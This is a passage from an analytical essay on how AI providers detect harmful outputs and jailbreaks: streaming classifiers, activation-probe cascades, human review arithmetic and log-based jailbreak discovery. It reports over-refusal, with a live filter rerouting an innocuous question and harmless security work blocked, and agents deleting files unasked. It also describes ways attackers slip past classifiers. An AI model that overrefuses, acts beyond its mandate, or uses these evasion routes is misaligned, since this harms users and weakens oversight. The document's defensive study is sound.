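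Some of these attempts passed the input classifier and were blocked only by the output classifier. The researchers cut each of these answers at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. They used a language model to compare the remaining text with the answer of a model trained only to be helpful. It classified 117 of the cut answers as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

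In the test, this classifier seldom recognised harm too late. This is useful evidence because a classifier can score well on complete answers and still recognise harm only at the end. The test also used jailbreaks, whereas many benchmark answers come from plain requests.

The percentage is lower than the risk for an answer that reached the output classifier, because it also counts attempts that the input classifier had already stopped. The paper does not report how many attempts the input classifier stopped. The percentage also leaves out the 3.3% of attempts that the system failed to block. Including those, up to 4.5% of attempts could have given the attacker something harmful, though some of the answers may have been useless.

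Much also depends on the grader, which compared each fragment with a full answer and so may have passed a fragment that contained one crucial detail and little else. An expert with a specific gap in their knowledge might need only that detail.

Finally, the test counted single attempts, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.17% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts would be 69%. This is only a rough guide, because attempts are not independent in practice. Some methods fail every time and others work repeatedly. On the other hand, a buffer would have withheld the last few words before each cut, which might have prevented some of the 117 leaks, but the test did not measure how many.

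### When only the whole is harmful

Suppose a man gives a chatbot messages about his former partner and asks for a summary of her week. The chatbot answers in four sentences: "She leaves work at six on Tuesdays. She walks home through the park. Her flatmate is away until Friday. The side door of her building does not lock." Any of these sentences could appear in a harmless message between friends, but a stalker could use them together to work out when and where to find her alone.

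The Streaming Content Monitor would probably do poorly here. Its token scorer uses the earlier text, so it could in principle flag the side door because of what came before. But Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer in FineHarm only if it had at least one harmful sentence, which excludes answers that are harmful only as a whole. The number of harmful answers fell from 14,064 to 12,837 during labelling. Some of the missing answers may have been of this kind, though others may have had the wrong label.

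StreamGuard might do slightly better. After two sentences, most continuations would be about her shopping or her gym, and the score would stay low. After the third, more of them would focus on her being alone, and the score might rise in time to stop the fourth. Forecasting could therefore catch the harm one sentence earlier, if the model scoring the continuations had learned in training to recognise such combinations as harmful.

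SentGuard could withhold the fourth sentence but not the three already released, a limit it shares with any small buffer. It could stop earlier by treating the third sentence as uncertain, but it would then also interrupt the same summary for a friend who had offered to water the plants.

A perfect detector would face the same limit. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) built a monitor for fixed text patterns, each made of two parts that may appear anywhere in an answer. Frost proved that, for a defined class of patterns, the monitor always withholds the chunk that completes the pattern, however the stream divides the text, and found no errors in 101,653 test cases. But the user may already have the first part when the second arrives. Withholding the last part is enough if that part is the one that matters, but if each part adds about as much as the others, the user loses only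 a fraction of the answer.

Holding the complete answer avoids this and adds little delay for four short sentences. At 80 tokens a second, the model would write their roughly 50 tokens in just over half a second. For the 600-token answer in the earlier example, the extra wait was 7.6 seconds. A service could therefore routinely hold short answers and accept the risk only for long ones.

Even the complete text may not settle the question, since the woman's sister could have asked for the same summary to meet her after work. The man could also ask for each fact in a separate conversation, and then no single answer would contain all of them.

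### What is left for later detection

Streaming is no longer a good reason to detect openly harmful answers late. When the harm is plain from the first few sentences, a detector trained on unfinished text can usually stop the answer after a few dozen words, and buffering one short piece of text keeps most of those words off the screen. The first premise is therefore false for this large class of answers.

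It still holds for answers that the detector misses, answers whose useful detail comes before the recognisable harm, and answers that are harmful only in combination. The Streaming Content Monitor, StreamGuard and SentGuard would probably miss a larger share of harmful answers on a service under attack than they did in their tests, because they were tested on fixed sets of answers, whereas attackers change their methods until one gets past the detector. A single jailbreak that works could produce most of the harmful answers in the log, and a later check can examine those answers in full.

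## Why costly checks and human judgement come late

Besides streaming, Peng and colleagues gave two reasons why a provider might recognise harm only after the output reaches the user. Reviewing every output may take too much computing power, or the review method may be slow. The first reason has become much weaker since 2024. The second still applies to human review, because people read slowly and most of the conversations a detector flags are harmless.

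### The price of a second model

A classifier built on a language model has to read everything it judges, which adds to the cost of every conversation. The added cost depends mainly on the size of the classifier. The Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking everything with a model about as capable as the main one could double the cost. Smaller models trained for the task cost less to run. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tuned for deployment in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. For a service that spends $100 million a year running its models, that would add almost $24 million.

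The money spent on the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who exploited this by scattering a forbidden request across harmless-looking material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request.

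Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In tests by human attackers, it cut the rate of serious breaches by about half. A breach counted as serious if one method drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

### A cheap screen before a strong check

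Anthropic reduced the computing needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the first classifier uses a little extra computing, but the user still gets an answer if the stronger one finds nothing wrong. The provider can therefore set the first classifier's threshold low, so that it misses few attacks.

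If the strong check uses one unit of compute per exchange, the screen uses *c* units, and the screen passes a share *f* of the traffic to the strong check, the average compute per exchange is *c* + *f*. In Anthropic's first cascade, the screen used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of about 0.43 units. The screen accounted for more than three quarters of that, so it was the part worth making more efficient.

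The January 2026 version uses an activation probe as the screen, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal states instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so this calculation is the only extra work. In an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* based on Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

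When the screen uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, average compute use falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the first cascade's. This agrees with the saving Anthropic measured.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the probe averages its recent scores to make an isolated spike less likely to trigger the strong second-stage check. When an exchange reaches that stage, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the external classifier's, weighted at 45%. The combination worked better than either score alone. The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, whereas two external classifiers agree more often, including when they are wrong.

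| Design | Computing (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the overhead of the last design at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. It compares the design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Most of that improvement did not come from the cascade, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design already refused only 0.073%.

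The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute. The figure of 5.1 comes from a single serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. One more breach would have raised it to about 10, higher than the figures for both the exchange classifier and the first cascade. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found none for the first cascade either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

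### Watching an agent at work

Anthropic built its probe to detect questions about weapons of mass destruction. Cyber misuse is harder to detect, because an attacker's requests can look much like a defender's, and an AI agent may work through hundreds of pages of text and commands in one session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam.

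The Iris probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters. Unlike a linear probe, it carries a small memory from one token to the next, so its score for a command can reflect what the user asked for earlier. It was trained on more than a million labelled chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions trains the probe to locate the harm within a session, so its score should rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

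The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, detected 72.7% under the same limit on false alarms.

The gap almost disappears for whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1% and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. At this threshold, the probe's main advantage is locating the harm within a session, which matters a great deal for stopping an agent in time but much less for choosing which sessions to review the next day. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless sessions, the probe also led on whole sessions, detecting 80.2% compared with Kimi K3's 64.9%.

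The probe was trained for this task, while Kimi K3 was only given instructions. Kimi K3 did better on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, wrongly flagging 0.03% of them compared with the probe's 0.56%, but it judged each session as a whole while the probe monitored every token.

Reflection AI's overhead test held back each token until its score arrived, so it measured the overhead of a blocking check. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's total output by only 0.6%, but it ran on an extra graphics processor added to the four that ran Beam. Counting that processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the original four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds. Unless one extra processor can run the probe for many copies of the model, 4.8% is the better estimate of the reduction in output.

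Checking during the session still does not guarantee detection before the first harm. In 66% of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk. In another 28%, the first alert came after that chunk, and in 6% the probe raised no alert.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. It still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attackers got no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

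### What remains of the cost argument

Checking every answer during generation is no longer too expensive for a provider that runs its own model. Anthropic and Reflection AI have both built checks that run at a small fraction of the main model's cost. Kramár and colleagues found similar savings when checking user requests for cyber misuse. Their probe handles the clear cases alone and passes about 8% of requests to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for every request. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

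All these figures come from companies measuring their own systems. The compute figures are easier to trust than the detection rates because they come mostly from counting operations, while the detection rates depend on which attacks the testers tried.

Running the strongest available check on every exchange is still expensive. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe screens traffic first, and about 94.5% of it never reaches the more capable external classifier. If the probe doesn't flag an attack, the classifier can't catch it.

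Some companies also cannot use probes. A probe needs the model's activations, and a business that builds its product on another company's model usually receives only text. That business has to rely on the model provider's checks or pay for a separate text classifier. Even a provider with full access has to train a new probe for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

### Why slower classifiers can still do better

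Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they do not face the same limits on delay and computing.

Because of those limits, the classifiers Anthropic put into production were smaller than an earlier set of live classifiers it had tested in a public challenge, and they had to raise fewer false alarms. In that challenge, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question got past all eight. Anthropic warned that these changes might make the production classifiers less robust than the challenge suggested.

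The Iris probe learned from labels produced by a language model judge that had more time than a live check allows. The judge reads the complete session, divides it into chunks and works through a series of policy questions about each one, making several calls and exploring both possible answers when it is unsure. Users would not wait for all this after every command, but the probe is fast enough to run live and brings some of the benefit of the judge's offline work to the live check. Alfano and colleagues point out that the probe can beat a language model that makes a single call without being better than the judge that labelled its training data.

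An offline classifier can also use evidence that appeared after the answer was sent. An instruction to wipe a server may look like routine maintenance until the user asks, ten messages later, how to hide it from the owner. A live classifier that reads the later message can block the answers that follow, but only a later review of the record can correct the earlier verdict.

False alarms also do less harm offline, because nobody loses an answer. They seriously constrain live filters, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. When a reporter asked the model "What is protein?" for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the filters moved the conversation to a less capable model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. An offline monitor could have flagged the question without the reporter noticing. Anthropic's *System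 Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company still chose to block some harmless cybersecurity work for a wider safety margin.

Live classifiers now add only a few per cent or less to computing overhead, so false alarms are probably now the main reason to make them less strict than offline ones.

### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI combines checks that work at different speeds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), activation classifiers monitor the model in higher-risk uses. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the answer. Most users never notice this check because it delays only answers that look suspicious.

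Fast classifiers also check every conversation for topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and pass what they flag to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's policy. The reasoner can block a high-risk response.

For agents, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for actions the user did not ask for, such as deleting files. The agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen first. OpenAI probably lets the agent go ahead because waiting for approval at every step would make it too slow. Saving computing power is an unlikely reason, since the company already runs the monitor at "significant compute cost".

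The slowest checks are account reviews. When an account exceeds a risk threshold, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. Human reviewers therefore see only a small part of the traffic, after several layers of software have narrowed it down.

### The arithmetic of human review

On a large service, a person cannot check an answer before it is delivered. At the 80 tokens a second assumed in earlier examples, a model writes a 600-token answer in 7.5 seconds. A reviewer who took three minutes would need 24 times as long, even if they started immediately. In practice, most of the delay comes from the time an answer spends in the queue before review.

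Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At three minutes each, reading them takes 505 hours, which would occupy 63 reviewers for an eight-hour day. If reviewers work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the company has to employ about 88.

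Because harmful conversations are so rare, only one flagged conversation in 106 is harmful. The number of reviewers needed therefore depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Even with 1,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 100, the service would need only 68 reviewers instead of 63.

The provider can change the detector's threshold or add a second automated stage. The table uses invented rates. At the higher threshold, the detector catches 80% of harmful conversations and flags 0.01% of harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it catches 99% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. The second stage is a slower model judge that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

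| Set-up | Harmful conversations sent to reviewers | False alarms sent to reviewers | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 10,000 | 63 |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Lower threshold | 99 | 100,000 | 626 |
| Original threshold, then a second stage | 90 | 200 | 2 |
| Lower threshold, then a second stage | 94 | 2,000 | 13 |

Raising the threshold means 56 fewer reviewers are needed but misses 15 more harmful conversations. The second stage means 61 fewer are needed and misses only five more. It also needs little computing, because it checks only about 0.1% of the traffic. If judging a conversation took ten times as much computing as the conversation itself, the second stage would add about 1% to the service's computing.

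The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the judge removes 98% of the false alarms. These are the harmless conversations that the first detector rated most harmful, and the judge may well misclassify them too. If it removed only 80% of them, the service would need 13 reviewers instead of two, which is still far fewer than 63.

Anthropic's January 2026 cascade flagged 0.05% of its production traffic. If the same rate applied to whole conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day would get about 5,000 flags and need 31 reviewers. The Iris probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions at the threshold used for its headline result. At the same volume, that would mean about 56,000 false alarms a day and 350 reviewers. The probe could be useful for pausing an agent at that threshold, but its alerts would need another automated check before they reached a human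 reviewer.

A provider with too few reviewers falls further behind every day. Twenty people reading 160 conversations each would get through 3,200 of the 10,095 flags in the first example and leave nearly 6,900 unread. Starting with the highest scores would help them catch obvious cases. But a skilful jailbreak is likely to have a low score because it is good at avoiding detection, so it could remain unread until the log is deleted.

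### What people add

People are most useful when the answer depends on something a model judge does not know or has got wrong. A virologist may recognise that a detail is useless in a laboratory, or that an innocent-looking correction fixes the one step that was failing. OpenAI has experts in biology and cybersecurity validate the examples it uses to test its monitors. This is a better use of their time than reading the daily queue, because one corrected example can affect how the system classifies many conversations.

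A person can also look beyond the transcript. Someone investigating a suspicious penetration test can contact the customer and ask whether the owner of the target system agreed to it. A model judge with only the transcript has to guess, though it could do some of this checking if the provider gave it account records and a way to send messages.

The case for human accountability is strongest when the provider is about to close an account or contact the police. A mistake can then seriously harm an innocent user, who should be able to have a responsible person review the decision. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" that may also affect valuable defensive work.

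Models now make most of the routine judgements in the systems described here. Sharma and colleagues used language models to list the details expected in a harmful answer and then score each attacker's answer against the list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used the same method in tests that included 695,000 attempts on the older design alone. One person reading those at three minutes each would need more than 4,300 working days. The Iris probe learned entirely from labels produced by a language model.

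The Iris project also shows why a person should check the model judge. The probe flagged many chunks that the judge labelled harmless. The researchers read some of these chunks, taken from sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and many appeared harmful. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms were therefore probably the judge's mistakes.

The judge also left a chunk unlabelled if it reached different verdicts through different lines of reasoning, and the researchers excluded those chunks from the scores. The 93.1% detection rate therefore covers only cases clear enough for a model to label consistently. The test did not measure how well the probe handles unclear cases, where an expert's opinion would be most useful.

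Human judgement can come early if it concerns the user instead of the answer. Anthropic manually vets customers who need access without the live classifiers, checking whether the organisation is legitimate and how well it protects its systems. One review can cover thousands of later conversations. People can also supervise a model during use when there is less traffic. When OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra internally, a monitor alerts staff, who can stop the work while it is running.

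## Finding new jailbreaks in recorded conversations

When an offline monitor flags an answer in the log, the provider knows that the answer is harmful but not why the model gave it. The model may have failed to refuse one question, or the user may have found a jailbreak that works just as well on many other questions. To block the jailbreak next time, the provider has to find the part of the input that caused the harmful answer.

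Universal jailbreaks make this easier because many of them are templates. A user copies a long role-play from a website and adds a request at the end. Blocking the template works better than blocking the request, because the next user will add a different request to the same role-play.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of keeping up with new jailbreak templates. One was to retrain an input classifier every week. The other, which they call active monitoring, was to start from harmful answers and test the prompts that produced them.

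### Ten months of jailbreaks

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from using a provider's own traffic, so they built a substitute dataset. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

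The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have used each day. They come from 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on templates. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day from 76 templates and gave each one its own harmful request. About half the time they favoured the templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and otherwise those gaining votes fastest, as someone following trends might.

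With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template appears about 40 times on average. Once a classifier has learned a template, the same wording will keep appearing with only the request changed. Attackers who rewrite their templates would probably be harder to keep up with.

Even so, a classifier trained on the first month's data and never retrained got steadily worse. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

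### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's traffic to retrain the classifier would be very expensive, so Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month. Each week after that, the current version of the classifier labelled every new request as a jailbreak or harmless. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added them to the earlier data and trained a new version.

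At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The classifier retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3%, and retraining on human labels did no better.

A classifier can improve by learning from its own output because it only has to recognise jailbreaks that differ slightly from those it already detects. Suppose it scores a familiar role-play at 0.99 and a version with a new paragraph at 0.8. Both scores are above the threshold, so both versions get the label "jailbreak", and retraining raises the score of the new one. If next week's version changes a little more, the retrained classifier is more likely to detect it than the original was.

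Retraining the classifier on its own labels fails when a new jailbreak method appears suddenly. Suppose 50 people each submit one input using the method in its first week, and the classifier recognises five. The other 45 inputs enter the training data labelled "harmless", so the next version learns that such inputs are mostly safe and becomes worse at catching the method.

Piet and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem when they started with less human-labelled data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

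| Human labels at the start | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

When the classifier had only a week of human labels, retraining it on its own labels made it slightly worse than not retraining it, and retraining less often made it worse still. This evidence is weak because the researchers ran these variations only once and the differences are small. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining still helped, raising the detection rate from 95.5% to 97.3%.

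To save computing power, the researchers tried retraining the classifier on only the half of the data it was least sure about. This also failed, with the classifier catching 97.8% of jailbreaks, no better than without retraining. A classifier is most likely to mislabel data it is unsure about, so this approach concentrates labeling mistakes in the training data.

### Working back from a harmful answer

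Active monitoring doesn't depend on what a jailbreak looks like. It tests whether the suspected template gets harmful answers to other requests, in four steps:

1. **Keep the conversations with harmful answers.** The researchers used OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that checks text for several kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm.
2. **Separate the template from the request.** A language model copies the input but puts a placeholder where the harmful request was. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
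3. **Try the template on other requests.** The system inserts ten known harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each result to a small model, Mistral 7B. Each request concerns a different kind of harm, and the model normally refuses all ten.
4. **Count the kinds of harm in the answers.** If there are at least five, the system flags the template as a jailbreak.

The system counts kinds of harm because a simple count of harmful answers could be misleading. If the original input was a long, violent story, the model might ignore each new request and continue the story, giving ten harmful answers, all violent. The system would count one kind of harm and correctly conclude that the input was not a universal jailbreak. If the original input was just a harmful question that the model should have refused, the model will usually refuse the ten replacements, and the count will be close to zero.

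With a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all attempts. Of every 1,000 attempts, about 850 drew an answer that the moderation service recognised as harmful, and the later steps confirmed 815 of these. Most of the other 35 were weak jailbreaks or had been written for one request. An input written for one request can still do harm, but the provider gains less from blocking it because nobody can reuse it for other requests.

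Some false alarms came from Mistral, which occasionally answers harmful requests without any jailbreak. Others came from the moderation service, which flagged harmless text because it contained words such as "abuse". In one case, the user had only asked for a summary of research on how the media make parents aware of child abuse. A provider could avoid some of Mistral's errors by running the test on its own model. This would cost more, but it would also show whether the jailbreak works on the model the provider has to protect.

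In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce too many alarms for reviewers to check. But an analyst looking for new jailbreaks doesn't have to read them all, because software can group inputs that share a template and the analyst can read one from each group. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring in this way to show analysts possible threats, but doubt that it is accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically.

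Active monitoring's main strength is finding unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate attacks automatically, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among the GCG attempts that drew harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% and the weekly retrained classifier caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%. Most of active monitoring's misses came at the second step, because these programs can produce nonsensical text that is hard to separate from the request.

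A 51% detection rate would be poor for a filter that has to block every attack, but it may be enough for discovery, because one detection can reveal the whole template. If each use had an independent 51% chance of detection, the chance of missing ten uses in a row would be less than 0.1%. But the chances are not independent, because a system that can't separate a template from one request will probably struggle with the same template the next time.

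On the main dataset, adding active monitoring to the retrained classifier raised the share of jailbreaks caught only from 99.8% to 99.9%, while false positives rose from 1% to 1.1%. The paper also reports that 57% of the jailbreaks the classifier missed had drawn harmful answers, and that active monitoring could detect 75% of those. The 75% probably comes from very few cases. A miss rate of 0.2% on a dataset of this size implies about seven missed jailbreaks, and the percentages would fit if four of the seven drew harmful answers and active monitoring caught three.

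The study covers attacks that are fairly easy to detect. Apart from the AutoDAN and GCG test, people wrote the jailbreaks, and each one is a single message that works for many requests. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who did adapt could spread the jailbreak over several messages or try to make the answer look harmless.

### What the harm detector misses

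Active monitoring begins with a harm detector. If the detector classifies a harmful answer as safe, the system never tests the jailbreak template and no analyst sees it. The jailbreak never becomes a training example, so the next version of the defence is no better at stopping it.

Coded answers can get past a classifier that reads only the answer. Anthropic gives the example of an answer that uses "food flavourings" to mean chemical reagents. An exchange classifier, which also reads the request, is more likely to catch this, so a provider has reason to use one on the log too.

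The 95.9% detection rate excludes such cases because it covers only jailbreaks whose answers the moderation service had recognised as harmful. About 150 of every 1,000 attempts fell outside that group. Many of these jailbreaks were weak, but some worked well when Piet and colleagues tried them on ten further harmful requests. Often the original request had been too mild to produce an answer that the service would flag.

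The researchers expect the system to catch an effective jailbreak soon after it becomes popular, because someone will use it for a more obviously harmful request. That is reasonable if the jailbreak only persuades the model to comply, but less convincing if it also disguises the answer, because every use may then look harmless.

Reading a random sample of conversations could in principle reveal such jailbreaks, but harmful conversations are too rare for this to be practical. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million conversations each day are harmful, and the detector misses five of them. A reviewer who read 160 random conversations every working day would find a missed one about once every 50 years.

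A provider can learn more by testing its monitor on traffic that it knows contains attacks. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned to run its offline classifiers on the conversations of people it pays to look for jailbreaks. If these testers reported 20 successful attacks and the classifiers flagged 15 of them, the company would know that the classifiers had missed a quarter, and it could study those five. This miss rate would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

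### Looking for unusual inputs

A provider can also search for inputs unlike any in its training data, whether or not the answers seem harmful. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small input classifier. It measures how far each new prompt is from the typical safe prompt and the typical unsafe prompt in the classifier's internal representation of the text. If the prompt is far from both, the classifier flags it as a possible new jailbreak and is then trained on it. In the researchers' own test, the classifier found 95.5% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar kinds, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

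AdaptiveGuard did less well in a later comparison by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026). *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tested it on six threats that had got past a commercial filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor. It raised no alarm for two of them, both new kinds of misinformation in ordinary language, so it never adapted to them. For the other four, including three jailbreak techniques, it flagged only 20 to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues were comparing it with their own system, but they let AdaptiveGuard train on all the examples, including those it hadn't flagged.

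Sangfor's own system looks for unfamiliar topics. It compares each conversation with the ten most similar training examples and keeps the conversation if it is unusually different from them. It then groups similar conversations and sends a group to analysts only if it contains at least 30 conversations. This minimum removes one-off oddities, but it would also hide a new kind of misuse that only a few people had tried.

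Sangfor relies on people to find new jailbreak techniques, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of such varied attacks unreliable. Its security team collects techniques from customers' reports, internal tests, research papers and online forums. The team writes a description of each technique and gathers at least 30 examples before the system starts building a new filter.

Someone also has to confirm every new threat, which takes about two hours, including preparing examples. Without this step, an attacker could send large numbers of strange but harmless messages and trick the system into learning to block them. From April to June 2026, the system successfully updated the filter for 14 of 15 new threats. Updates took 16 to 24 hours, including confirmation. That doesn't include the time between an attacker's first use of a technique and when Sangfor heard of it, so the full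 period of exposure was longer.

A provider may know that a series of messages are attacks but not whether they use a new method. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test for this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. Their system stores examples of each known method. For each new prompt, it calculates the share of a method's examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the prompt is. If the share is small, the method is a poor explanation for the prompt.

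The system converts this share, *p*, into a score, −log *p*. A prompt that comes from a known method scores about 1 on average for that method. If only one in 100 examples is as unusual as the new prompt, the score is 4.6. For each method, the system averages the scores of the last ten prompts, and then it takes the lowest of these averages. It raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, because then no known method explains the series well. Taking the lowest average means that an attacker who switches from one known method to another seldom causes an alarm.

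In experiments with 11 attack methods, each treated as unknown in turn, this version detected the new method in 45.8% of series. A version that used the whole history instead of the last ten prompts detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that contained only one known method. The test missed new methods mainly when they resembled known ones.

Weekly retraining works best on new jailbreaks that resemble old ones, so the two approaches could complement each other. But Qian and colleagues assume that the provider has already separated the attack prompts from ordinary traffic, and that these prompts come from one method at a time. A busy service has many attackers using different methods at once, so the provider would first have to sort their messages, perhaps by account.

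### Bounties, informants and automated attackers

Providers can also learn of jailbreaks without finding them in their own logs, for example by offering a bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a working jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked for and how detailed the answers were. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester might need 50 hours to find a very good one, which would make the top reward $520 an hour. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000. It also made the programme permanent, though testers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

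A provider learns more from a bounty report than from a flagged conversation. The tester knows which part of the input matters and has already tried it on several questions, so the provider has less need to reconstruct the template. Testers also find jailbreaks whose answers the provider's detectors would have missed. But bounties work only if testers would rather report a jailbreak than sell it or use it. Anthropic therefore pays other companies to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks on sale and stolen access keys. If jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, Anthropic may raise the bounty.

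A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a security researcher's allegation that Anthropic left emails about its models' weaknesses unanswered and that one jailbreak still works. The claim comes from the researcher alone, but if it is true, the delay came after the jailbreak was discovered.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do, and software can now do much of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a comparison between its automated red-teaming system and the bounty programmes it had run that year on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers, for 24 cases in all. The automated system found a better jailbreak than the best human entry in 23 cases and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty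 programmes had run for weeks or months.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the system, Anvil, describes the work of human testers in one of the bounty programmes. They spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on it, but found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil also got past the safeguards in all 24 of its cybersecurity tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each time.

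If automated red-teaming finds a jailbreak before anyone else uses it, there is no detection delay, and a provider that fixes the weakness in time avoids the exposure window. Successful attacks can also serve as training examples. These can include attacks whose answers the harm detector missed, as long as something other than that detector judges whether the attacks worked. However, Anthropic's result concerns the strength of the best jailbreak for each question, and people may still find kinds of attack that the software doesn't try. Attackers with capable models could also build similar systems.

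An attacker may also find a jailbreak and keep it secret. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to stay secret for long, because many other people are looking for jailbreaks and would report or publish the same method. This argument is weaker for an unusual method that an attacker uses only a few times a week. Conversations that use it might never form a group large enough for analysts to notice, and the provider would have a better chance of catching the attacker by combining evidence from several conversations.

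## Detecting misuse spread over many conversations and accounts

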